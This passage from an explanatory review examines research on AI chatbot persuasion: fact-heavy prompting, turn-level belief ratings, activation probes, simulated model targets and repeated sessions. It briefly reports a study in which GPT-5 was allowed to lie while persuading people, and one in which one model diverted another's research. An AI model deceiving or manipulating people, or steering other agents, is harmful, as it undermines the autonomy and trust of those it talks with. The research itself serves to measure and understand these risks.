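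*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found no relationship between the length of a chatbot's answers and how much it changed people's confidence. However, answer length changed along with the features the experiment tested, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of length.

### When asking for more facts backfires

Instructing a model to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. They gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or the fact-heavy instruction from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college tuition for illegal immigrants.

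The table shows how much each model increased the share of people who agreed with the position it argued for, in percentage points compared with a control group. These figures count people who switched positions, so they aren't comparable with average changes on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Plain instruction | Fact-heavy instruction | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
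| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

Both GPT models became less persuasive when told to concentrate on facts. GPT-4.1's drop is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's drop also appears on the original five-point scale, where, for example, its effect on people it tried to turn against a higher minimum wage fell from 0.78 to 0.61 points. Most of the gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance, but the first experiment shows a clearer gain for Claude Sonnet 4, whose effect rose from 0.56 to 0.65 points on the five-point scale.

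Chen and colleagues did not count claims, so the experiments don't show whether GPT made more claims and became less persuasive as a result. They did have another model rate 4,790 conversations for how much each relied on named sources, evidence and numbers. The fact-heavy instruction raised these ratings, but conversations with higher ratings were no more persuasive.

When GPT-5 switched to facts, it may have given up a more useful strategy, urging people to take a concrete step such as contacting a representative. It was unusually likely to do this under the plain instruction, and this strategy had the strongest association with attitude change. The attitude change could easily have come first, though, since a chatbot has more reason to suggest action to someone who has started to agree.

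The second experiment also provides a comparison of word counts. All four models had the same median number of turns, which was about four if the researchers counted each side's messages separately, as they did in their earlier paper.

| Model | Median words by AI | Median words by participant | Increase in share taking its side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1,096 | 50 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 769 | 79 | 18.7 |
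| Grok 4 | 579 | 82 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 562 | 68 | 14.7 |

GPT-5 wrote 43% more than Claude but was no more persuasive, and Gemini and Grok wrote almost the same number of words but had somewhat different effects. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether one model would be more persuasive if it wrote more. The survey moved participants on after 500 seconds. Reading GPT-5's messages in full would take more than half that time, which may be why participants wrote less to it than to any other model.

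Extra claims that change people's attitudes may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), instructing models to provide information about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to change behavior, such as signing petitions. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (r = 0.85) but not with behavior change (r = −0.16). Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had the AI in their later donation experiment present facts about what a donation would achieve. They did not vary the number of facts, so the experiment can't show whether giving more would have raised more money.

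## Belief ratings taken after every message

Most chatbot studies measure belief only before and after the conversation. Two people may both end up 20 points closer to the AI's position, even though one moved 20 points after the first message and the other moved 5 points after each of four messages. Researchers can distinguish these patterns by repeating the belief question after every AI message. Each answer is called a *turn-level belief report*.

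### Following one person through a chat

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* presents a system for collecting these reports, called PersuasionTrace. It writes one person's ratings as

b_pre, b_1, b_2, …, b_t, b_post

Here b_pre is the person's belief before the chat, b_t is their belief after the AI's message number t, and b_post is their belief at the end. The AI supports the statement with some people and opposes it with others, so the researchers count any movement towards the AI's side as positive:

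total change = s × (b_post − b_pre)

where s is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. The change that came with a single message is s × (b_t − b_(t−1)), with b_pre standing in for b_0.

Suppose someone starts at 80, the AI argues against the statement, and the person's ratings after its four messages are 62, 58, 61 and 60. The messages moved this person 18, 4, −3 and 1 points toward the AI's position. A study that measured belief only before and after the conversation would record the total change of 20 points but would not show that nearly all of it came with the first message.

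When everyone has the same number of turns, the same people supply every point on the curve, so self-selection can't distort it. But someone giving a rating after the second message is still mid-conversation, has already answered the question twice, and expects to answer it again. They might have answered differently if the chat had ended there, so the result isn't quite a dose-response curve.

### Two groups of paths

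The PersuasionTrace researchers recruited Americans online and used GPT-5 as the persuader. It argued for a statement if the person had rated their agreement at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. The published message-by-message ratings come from 84 people who discussed the statement "Social media are making people stupid" for four turns. Of these, 54 began at 65 or higher, so GPT-5 mostly argued against the statement.

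The researchers told GPT-5 to keep each message under 300 characters and allowed it to lie. Four messages of that length contain about 200 words, roughly as many as the slowed AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment wrote in four turns.

Participants' belief ratings followed two patterns. For 44 people, the ratings barely changed, with an average final change of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other 40, the average final change was 0.437. Their ratings changed a lot early on, then moved partway back and leveled off.

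To find these groups, the researchers first normalized the paths so that they all started from the same point. They then dropped this shared starting point and rescaled the ratings at each remaining turn to have the same average and spread across people, so that turns with widely scattered ratings wouldn't dominate the comparison.

They then used *k-means clustering*, which sorts paths into a chosen number of groups, here two. The procedure assigns each path to the nearer of two average paths, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

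K-means always produces the number of groups it is set to produce, so the result doesn't show that there are two kinds of people. If total change followed a single bell curve with an average of 23 points and a standard deviation of 25, cutting that curve in half would give groups averaging about 3 and 43 points, almost the same as the published averages.

The researchers warn that their clusters mostly reflect how much people's beliefs changed overall, and that detecting finer differences in timing would need more data. Dividing each person's path by their total change would have isolated the timing, but that doesn't work for people whose total change is close to zero.

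The early jump and partial return are harder to attribute to the sorting, because the clustering used ratings from every turn and would not obviously favor people whose early ratings were unusually high. If the pattern is real, later messages added nothing on average for the people who moved most, and some of the first change wore off within minutes. That would fit the experiment by Costello and colleagues in which one message produced about 79% of the effect of three turns.

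People who agreed more strongly at the start were also more likely to be in the larger-shift group, with each standard deviation of initial agreement multiplying the odds by about 2.8. People who began near 100 had more room to move, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion. Emotional language from the AI was also associated with larger shifts (p = 0.043), although GPT-5 may have written more emotionally to people who were already being persuaded.

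The other human results in the paper are mostly about total change. GPT-5 moved people more than a neutral chat did in three further groups:

- 32 people who discussed a range of general statements for four turns
- 106 people who discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a stressful job, for two to ten turns
- 24 people who talked with the AI by voice for four turns

In the group of 32, people changed their beliefs less when the AI tried harder to establish its credibility, by about 10 points for each standard deviation increase in that effort (p = 0.048). The association was in the same direction in 750 debates from an earlier study. However, only nine people had neutral chats, and the researchers collected data from some groups at different times, so comparisons between the groups are weaker than in a fully randomized experiment.

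### What an average curve can hide

The invented numbers below show how far belief has moved towards the AI's position after each message in two populations. In the first, half the people resist and half move early. In the second, everyone follows the same path.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population 1, resistant half | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Population 1, early movers | 52 | 49 | 44 | 44 |
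| Population 1, average | 27 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Population 2, everyone | 27 | 26 | 24 | 24 |

The two populations have identical average curves, which rise 27 points at once and then fall slightly, but nobody in the first population follows this pattern. To persuade more people there, a campaign would need a different argument for the resistant half, and it could not learn about them from the average.

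Averaging ratings across people can make sudden changes of mind look gradual. Looking at each person's ratings separately avoids this, but single ratings are noisy, so a jump of 10 points may just be a careless movement of the slider. In PersuasionTrace, no AI message comes between the last two ratings, b_4 and b_post, so the difference between them gives a rough indication of how much ratings vary without further persuasion.

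### A second listener in the chat

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, also followed people through a conversation of fixed length. They assigned 480 Japanese adults to four conditions of 120 people each. In every condition, GPT-4.1 spent five turns encouraging the participant to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of them, a second AI agent called Yuu joined as another listener.

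Yuu began by raising doubts. In two conditions it adopted the persuader's view in the third turn, and in the other it never did. Some participants also had five turns of small talk with Yuu beforehand.

After the chat, participants went back through their own messages and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they had accepted the persuasion when they wrote each one. These ratings rely on memory, so they are weaker evidence than ratings given during the chat. Someone who ended up convinced may remember being convinced earlier than they were, or may reconstruct a gradual change because that seems natural.

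The table shows both how acceptance developed and the final change in attitude, which the researchers measured separately on a five-point scale. The last column gives this change relative to the condition in which Yuu stayed unconvinced.

| Other listener | When acceptance rose | Extra attitude change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Early, then gradually | 0.36 |
| Yuu, convinced in turn 3, after small talk | Sharply in turn 3 | 0.63 |
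| Yuu, convinced in turn 3, no small talk | Sharply in turn 3 | 0.20 |
| Yuu, never convinced, after small talk | Slowly throughout | – |

When there was no second listener, acceptance was higher in the second turn than in the first, but did not differ significantly between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth. This resembles a plateau after about three turns. Small further gains may have gone undetected, because a five-point scale is coarse and people who have already chosen 4 or 5 can't raise their rating much.

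The sharp rise in turn 3 suggests that the point where acceptance levels off depends on what happens in the conversation, not only on the number of turns. But part of the rise was catching up, because in the first turn or two, while Yuu was still expressing doubts, participants' acceptance was lower than that of people who talked to the persuader alone.

The jump also did not reliably lead to more persuasion by the end. Neither condition in which Yuu came to agree produced significantly more attitude change than the persuader alone, and the estimate was slightly lower in the one without small talk. A steep change in ratings during a conversation can therefore make up for earlier losses without increasing the final amount of persuasion.

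The attitude measure has a flaw that affects the size of the change it records. Before the chat, Sasaki and Inaba asked how often people usually ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they asked what people would like to do. Someone who had always wanted to eat better would therefore appear to have changed. Every condition used the same questions, so comparisons between conditions are still fair.

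### Stance changes in longer debates

The chats in *Beyond One-Way Influence* were much longer. GPT-4o chatted with 166 Americans and argued against each person's initial view on one of 50 topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. The other 100 participants read a static statement.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to track changes in opinion during the chat instead of asking participants for their opinion. The model compared each pair of consecutive messages from a participant and labelled the second as showing more, less or the same agreement with the debated proposal. The share of pairs with a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn, and changes were rare from about the twenty-first comparison onwards.

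Participants had to send at least five messages and talk for at least ten minutes before they could leave. The first few comparisons therefore include everyone, while the late ones include only people who stayed longer or typed fast enough to fit many messages into the required time. In a sample of 25 conversations, the average length was just under nine turns. The longest conversation in the study had 24 turns, so the end of the curve represents unusual participants.

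The fall over the whole chat could occur because people's beliefs settle or because people whose beliefs change more easily leave. A curve for only the first five messages would avoid this ambiguity. So would a curve for only the people who stayed for at least ten turns, though it would describe just that group.

The labels also count movement in either direction, so they don't measure persuasion. A person who wavers three times and ends where they began contributes three changes. This seems to have happened often. On a five-point scale, opinions moved 0.87 points in one direction or the other after a standard chat and 0.75 after reading a static statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

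Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with about 90%. But they saw the labels before making their own judgments, which may have made them more likely to agree. People may also stop restating their opinion as a debate goes on, and a short late message, such as a question, would probably count as "no change" whatever its writer believed.

### Estimating belief from a model's activations

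Researchers can also estimate the course of a conversation from the internal workings of a language model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict something about the text:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are values learned from labeled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1.

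Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a probe on the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-3b, using roughly 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful persuasion attempts written by GPT-4o. They applied it to conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The probe estimated after every message whether the attempt would succeed.

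The probe's estimates were scored by how often they ranked a successful conversation above an unsuccessful one. The score peaked between the potential donor's fourth and sixth messages, about halfway through a typical ten-turn conversation. In conversations between AI models, it peaked in the last one or two messages.

The peak shows when the text reveals the outcome, which may be after the person changes their mind. Someone might decide to donate after the first appeal but say so only when asked. In these conversations, people typically stated their intention around the midpoint, after some small talk and an introduction to the charity.

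The probe also wrongly counted friendly language as agreement in one of the published examples. Its estimate fell sharply when the person refused to donate, as it should have, but rose again at the end when they wished the other person a nice day. Most of the original conversations were successful, so Jaipersaud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to produce more unsuccessful ones. Some of the contrast between successful and unsuccessful conversations may therefore be between human and AI writing.

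Probes don't interrupt the conversation, so they could be useful for chats without belief ratings. Researchers would first need to test them against ratings that people gave after each turn of a conversation with an AI. A probe that used the first two turns to predict b_2, the belief rating after the second turn, would measure something much closer to belief than a probe trained on outcomes.

### When asking changes the answer

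PersuasionTrace acknowledges that repeatedly asking people to rate their beliefs can change their behavior and may encourage them to settle on an answer. Repeated asking could have several effects, which would distort the belief curve in different ways.

*Consistency pressure* is the wish not to contradict oneself. A person who has just rated their belief at 60 may repeat that rating after a good argument, to avoid seeming easily swayed. This would make belief appear to level off sooner than it does.

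*Anchoring* means relying on an earlier number when choosing a new one. Suppose someone's belief drops from 80 to 60 after the first message and then stays there, but each rating they give is halfway between their previous rating and their real belief. Their ratings would be 70, 65, 62.5 and 61.25, so all four messages would seem to have persuaded them when only the first did.

Ratings could jump early because participants guess the study's aim. PersuasionTrace participants knew in advance that the conversation would be persuasive and that they would rate their belief after each message. Some may have lowered their rating after the first reply out of politeness, then moved back towards their real view, which is another possible explanation for how ratings changed in the larger-shift group. Sasaki and Inaba's participants had even more clues to the aim, because before the chat they practiced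 judging whether an AI agent had accepted persuasion.

Some studies already try to limit these effects in ratings taken before and after a chat. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied roughly ten-minute spoken conversations about feminism. They asked only one question about feminism, because several similar ones might have fixed people's initial position in their minds, and included it among questions on social media and climate change.

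People in the control group recorded their views aloud instead of talking to an AI, then answered the question again. Comparing the groups separates the AI's effect from any change that comes from thinking about the topic.

In the first study of their 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues had some participants rate their belief in a conspiracy theory before writing out the evidence for it, since writing might make them reflect and change their starting rating. They told others beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. A study that collects ratings after every message could use a similar warning to test whether participants are guessing what the researchers expect. If warned participants changed their ratings more after the first message than unwarned ones, some of the early change would probably be an attempt to give the expected answer.

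Neutral chats can show how repeated questions affect ratings without any persuasion. PersuasionTrace includes this control, in which participants rate a serious statement while discussing something like cats and dogs. The control has only nine people, so it can detect only large drifts in ratings. Even if their individual changes had a standard deviation of just 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average change would extend nearly 8 points either way.

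Researchers also can't use a neutral chat to tell whether repeated ratings weaken or strengthen an argument's effect. To find out, they would have to give all participants the same persuasive conversation and randomly assign half to rate their belief after every message and half to rate it only before and after the conversation. A difference in final belief would be the effect of the extra ratings. Equal final beliefs would be reassuring, but the ratings in between could still be inaccurate, because anchoring can distort them and leave the last one nearly right.

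The most direct way to check whether repeated ratings distort the average path of belief is to ask each person for only one rating during the chat, after a randomly chosen message. The average for each message then comes from different people, none of whom has answered the question earlier in the conversation. If this curve matched the one from repeated ratings, repetition would have distorted the average very little.

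This check needs many more people. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the same people's ratings after consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.9. Reliably detecting a 3-point change between two messages would take about 110 people if each rated their belief after both, but about 2,200 if each gave only one rating. The check also can't show how each person's belief changes, so researchers would still have to ask the same people repeatedly to learn whether an average combines distinct groups.

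## Simulated conversations between AI models

Many of the difficulties in measuring how length affects persuasion arise because human participants leave early, cost money and react to repeated questions. Some researchers therefore have one language model persuade another, the *simulated target*, which plays a person with a given opinion. The target doesn't end the conversation out of boredom or because it has been convinced, so researchers can choose the number of turns in every conversation. They can also reset the target to its starting opinion and give it a shorter conversation, which is impossible with a person.

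Simulated conversations are also cheap. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, the PersuasionTrace researchers analyzed 255 conversations with people, most of whom they paid $2.50 each. They also ran 7,290 simulated conversations to compare six persuaders on three kinds of simulated target. Paying that many people $2.50 each would have cost about $18,000.

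These advantages matter only if simulated targets change their minds in the way people do.

### How researchers score each turn

Researchers first give the target model an opinion, and often a personality. The persuader model then writes a message and the target replies. After each turn, either the target rates its own belief or a third model, the *judge*, reads the conversation so far and scores how much the target's opinion has changed.

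Researchers can measure a target's views during a conversation without influencing the rest of it. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), the target answered a multiple-choice question and then received three prewritten persuasive messages. The researchers repeated the question after each message but left these checks out of the conversation record, so the target's answers to them could not affect its later ones. A person who rates a belief after every message, by contrast, may try to stay consistent with earlier ratings. The researchers also recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, which can show its confidence weakening before the answer changes.

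### Conversations of up to six turns

In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models persuade simulated people with detailed personalities. In the debate part of the test, the target (DeepSeek-v3.2) posted an opinion taken from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and the persuader argued against it. A judge, also DeepSeek-v3.2, scored the persuader's effect from 1 (the target's attitude had not improved) through 5 (the target was leaning towards the persuader's view with some reservations) to 9 (the target fully accepted that view).

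In the main experiment's three-turn debates, average scores ranged from 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, to 6.1 for GPT-5.1. The researchers then ran six-turn debates with five models and had the judge score the first turn alone, the first two together, and so on. The stronger persuaders kept gaining as the debates went on, while the weaker ones leveled off earlier.

Dropout can't explain a plateau in these debates, because every conversation had six turns. Han and colleagues noticed that smaller persuaders sometimes repeated themselves, so the weaker models may have run out of arguments. If so, the length at which persuasion levels off depends partly on the persuader, and it might be longer for newer models than for older ones.

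But the repetition did not always lower the effect scores. The target may have kept shifting its position in response to repeated arguments, or the judge may have given higher scores to longer conversations. Either would make the curve keep rising after the persuader had run out of new arguments.

Han and colleagues also had to make the targets more stubborn because language models are too easy to influence. They added a line to each debater's personality saying that it held its position firmly and did not easily accept other views. Stronger or weaker wording could change how quickly the target's position shifted, so the curve depends partly on how the researchers wrote this line.

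Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, ran a small test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to divert GPT-5.4 mini's research. It succeeded in 20% of runs with a limit of four turns, 64% with eight, 67% with 16 and 100% with 32. The gain between four and eight turns is clear, but the test had only three runs at each of the two longest limits, so it doesn't show where the gains stop. It also used only this pair of models.

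### Longer messages with nothing in them

The length of a single message also affects whether a target model is persuaded. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had models argue for wrong answers to exam questions that the target had already answered correctly. Most increases in the persuader's length limit led the target to adopt the wrong answer more often.

The researchers then tested whether the extra content or the extra length was responsible. The persuader, Hunyuan-7B, wrote out its reasoning before its final message. When the target, Qwen2.5-7B, received only the final message, it adopted the wrong answer 46.3% of the time. When it also received the reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens (words or pieces of words), it did so 65.8% of the time.

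Next, the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that contained no new argument. The table shows how often the target adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

| Text in place of the reasoning | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank padding | 47.0 | 52.5 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Random tokens | 54.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 62.3 | 66.7 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

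A thousand tokens of blank padding were 21 points more persuasive than 20 tokens and slightly more persuasive than the real reasoning. The padding contained no arguments, but its results would look like a dose-response curve on a graph, so someone who saw only the length and the outcome might conclude that each additional argument had helped.

The content of the reasoning still made some difference. When the researchers replaced it with another model's reasoning about the same question, the target adopted the wrong answer 32.4% of the time, less often than with no reasoning. The replacement may have contradicted the rest of the message.

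People may also take length as a sign of a strong case, but a page of blank padding would hardly persuade them. The padding experiment used one pair of small models, and Zhao and colleagues found that stronger targets were generally harder to persuade, so newer models may be less sensitive to padding. Even so, if longer conversations persuade a model more, that is weak evidence about people unless the researchers have checked that empty text doesn't have the same effect.

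### Persuasion by restating the claim

PersuasionTrace includes a similar check for whole conversations. The researchers wrote a "naive" persuader that sent the same sentence in each of four turns, stating only that the proposition was true or that it was false. They compared it with GPT-5, using the same propositions and starting beliefs, and calculated

naive excess = average movement with the naive persuader − average movement with GPT-5

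Movement is the size of the change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Real arguments should move a realistic target more than bare repetition does, so the excess should be negative.

The naive persuader, which repeated one sentence, moved both ordinary model targets more than GPT-5's arguments did. The difference was 7.6 percentage points for a language model that played a person with a given starting belief. It was 9.8 points for a target that also received a description of how beliefs related to the topic depend on one another. In one conversation about internet censorship, the simpler target started with a belief of 2.7%, which rose to 3.0% with GPT-5 and to 92% with the naive persuader.

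The flaw also changed which persuaders looked best. When the researchers ranked the naive persuader against five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, it came second with the simpler target and first with the other. A developer who trained a chatbot to persuade such targets might therefore teach it to repeat itself.

These results make it risky to use ordinary model targets to estimate where persuasion levels off. A curve might keep rising because repetition alone sways the target, or flatten early because the target has already reached the end of the scale. Han and colleagues' stubborn targets may resist repetition better, but *Ψ-Bench* does not include a naive persuader to test this.

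The ordinary targets also responded differently depending on which side the persuader took. The researchers matched conversations in which the persuader supported a proposition with ones in which it opposed the same proposition, starting the target equally far from the persuader's side each time. The amount of movement differed by an average of 15 points for the simpler target and 24 points for the target with the description of related beliefs. For example, the second target went from 1% to 93% in favor of restoring felons' right to vote when the persuader supported it, but stayed at 99% when the persuader opposed it. A dose-response curve from this target would rise steeply or stay flat depending on the side the researchers assigned.

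### Comparing simulated targets with people

Han and colleagues checked their judge and their targets against real debates on ChangeMyView, where posters had marked the replies that changed their minds. The judge gave successful debates a higher effect score than unsuccessful ones 96% of the time, so it can detect persuasion when a poster expresses it.

The simulated people were much less accurate. The researchers removed the poster's last message from each debate, had the target write a replacement, and asked the judge to score the result. Successful debates scored higher than unsuccessful ones only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without a personality description, the figure was 61%. The target therefore often failed to match the real poster in whether they changed their mind, even after reading the rest of the debate.

 

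In a small study, five people had a total of 50 three-turn debates with one persuader, and simulated versions of them debated the same persuader on the same topics. The persuader's average effect score was 4.9 with the real people and 4.8 with the simulated ones, but the correlation between paired conversations was only 0.45. The simulated people were about right on average but much less reliable for individual conversations. The study also did not test the simulations against real people in turns four to six, where the stronger and weaker persuaders diverged.

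Persuasion may also occur at a different point in AI-written dialogues than in human conversations. Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 identify the turn in which persuasion occurred in 56 AI-written dialogues and 100 charity conversations between people. Persuasion usually occurred in the final turn of the AI-written dialogues but was spread over the middle and later turns of the human conversations. The topics also differed, and a model that writes both sides of a dialogue may end it once the target agrees.

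### A target with explicit beliefs

PersuasionTrace introduces a third target, designed to correct the faults of the ordinary ones. It stores its beliefs in a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked statements in which the probability of one depends on the others. For example, someone who comes to believe that short videos reduce attention spans should also become more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. The paper includes networks for 27 propositions, with an average of 3.45 related beliefs each.

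After each message from the persuader, the target goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments and scores which beliefs each one concerns, how strongly it supports the persuader's side, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A formula updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

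For an argument that supports the persuader's side, the formula multiplies the odds of the related belief by

1 + f × 2(p − 0.5)

Here p is the argument's support for the persuader's side, from 0 to 1, and f is its force, which depends on its relevance and on whether its style suits the target. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.4, which raises a belief from 50% to 58%. A second argument of the same strength raises it to 66%.

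The naive persuader moved this target less than GPT-5 did, an excess of −0.069, and came last of six. The target's responses also depended less on which side the persuader took, with an average difference of 8 points. But its resistance to repetition probably comes from the formula, which gives little weight to a sentence without logic, emotion or authority. The researchers did not try the naive persuader on people, so nobody knows what excess a realistic target should have.

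The formula also limits what the simulated target can show about long conversations. It has no term for boredom, irritation or growing trust, or for whether the target has heard an argument before. Belief falls back only if the target reads one of the persuader's arguments as favoring the other side. Among real people in PersuasionTrace, the group whose beliefs moved most jumped early and then drifted partway back, which the formula doesn't obviously explain.

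GPT-5.4 read conversations, along with the belief ratings after each message, and scored how human the targets seemed from 0 to 100. The Bayesian-network target averaged 81.3, real people 80.0, and the two ordinary targets about 64. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The scores measure how human a target looks to a language model, and a target that scores well may not change its mind as people do.

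A stricter test compared the targets' final beliefs with those of real people. It used 84 conversations about whether social media make people stupid. The researchers started each target with one person's beliefs, then compared its final beliefs with those of another person who had started with similar beliefs. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prediction from | Average error |
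| --- | --- |
| Bayesian-network target | 0.1429 |
| Model told how the beliefs are related | 0.1450 |
| Ordinary model target | 0.1454 |
| Another real person | 0.1507 |

The Bayesian-network target's error was a quarter of a point smaller than the ordinary target's on a 100-point scale, a reduction of less than 2%. The researchers call this a pilot signal, not a decisive difference. All three targets also predicted a person's outcome more accurately than another real person's outcome did. This doesn't show that the targets behave like people, because individuals vary, and a prediction close to the average will usually be nearer to someone's outcome than a randomly chosen person's would be.

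The error combines final beliefs with total changes in related beliefs, so it doesn't show whether a target changes its mind at the same point in the conversation as people do. A target could have a small error even if it changed its mind in the fourth turn and people did so in the first. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments with the recorded reactions of ChangeMyView posters to the same arguments, but only for single-round persuasion. To test whether simulated persuasion varies with conversation length as it does in people, researchers would have to compare the target's belief with people's ratings after every message, including in conversations longer than the four turns PersuasionTrace mostly used.

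## Repeated conversations over days and weeks

A campaign could increase a person's total conversation time with a chatbot by adding sessions over days or weeks instead of lengthening each one. A second session might add to the effect of the first or only restore what has faded, depending partly on how quickly the effect of a single session wears off. People might also become more resistant with each session.

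### How much of one session's effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted participants again a month after their first experiment. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the first chat's effect remained, as did 42% of the effect of a second chat, which drew on a wider set of issues.

In the follow-up to the 2026 study, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again in September 2026, a median of 10 months after their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation 4.5 months later.

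These figures suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 points in ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but a small part of the change seems to last much longer than the rest.

Changes in some beliefs seem to fade less than changes in political opinions. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues found with three-turn chats lasted at least two months. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of those acts with a chatbot that argued for a stricter or more lenient view. They found that the changes in ratings had not faded after two weeks.

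Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the chatbot argued for leniency, and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot also fell slightly over the two weeks, from 5.58 to 5.38. Compared with those, the persuasive chatbot lowered ratings by 0.47 points both immediately and at the follow-up, so its effect held steady, although the researchers describe it as growing.

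The chatbot argued for leniency only when a person's first rating was high. High ratings tend to fall when people answer again, so these ratings might have fallen without the chatbot's arguments. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation, but the sample was small.

### What a second session could do

Suppose one session moves people 10 points, 40% of any change remains a month later, and everyone has one session a month on the same issue. If each session adds a full 10 points, the total change after session n is

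T(n) = 10 + 0.4 × T(n − 1)

If each session adds 10 points and 40% of the total effect lasts until the next session, the total is 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 points after the first four sessions. It levels off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 16.7 points, because people then lose 10 points between sessions and regain them at the next one.

The calculation assumes that the tenth session is as persuasive as the first, that old and new changes fade at the same constant rate, and that nothing else influences people's views between sessions. The ten-month follow-up casts doubt on the constant rate. If 14% of each session's effect never faded, and the rest faded fast enough to leave 40% of the original effect after a month, ten sessions would produce a change of about 26 points. Each further session would add 1.4 points.

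The assumptions fail for weekly sessions. At the same constant rate of fading, about 81% of the change would remain after each week, and the total would level off at more than 50 points. Many people can't move that far on a 0–100 scale, so later sessions would have to become less effective.

The table compares the first calculation with two alternatives. In one, a later session only brings people back to the level they reached after the first. In the other, people become resistant, and each session adds half as much as the one before.

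| Effect of later sessions | After session 1 | Before session 2 | After session 2 | After session 3 | After session 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add in full | 10 | 4 | 14 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| Only restore | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Add half as much each time | 10 | 4 | 9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

In all three cases, people move towards the chatbot's position during the second session. Measuring only the change within each session could therefore make the recovery of an effect that faded between sessions look like additional persuasion.

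To avoid this, researchers could randomly assign people to a persuasive or neutral chat in the first month, and again in the second. They would then compare people who had two persuasive chats with people who had only the second one. In the example, those with only the second would have moved 10 points, and those with both would have moved 14, 10 or 9.

If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 220 people per group would be enough to distinguish an average change of 14 points from one of 10. Distinguishing 10 from 9 would take about 3,500 per group, but a third session would make this much easier because the difference would grow to almost 4 points. No published study appears to have used this design with a persuasive chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

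### Four weekly sessions on one topic

*Talk2AI* comes closest to testing repeated conversations on a single topic. Each person discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation in four weekly sessions. After each session, Carrillo and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

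Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analyzed how these ratings changed over the four weeks. They sorted the ratings into five bands and counted how often people moved from one band to another between sessions. They then compared these counts with those expected if the ratings after the first week were shuffled.

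People stayed in the same band more often than in the shuffled data, and they rarely moved to a distant one. Those who were highly convinced of their initial arguments after the first session rarely became much less convinced. Across the questions, the median change from one week to the next was about 10 points in either direction.

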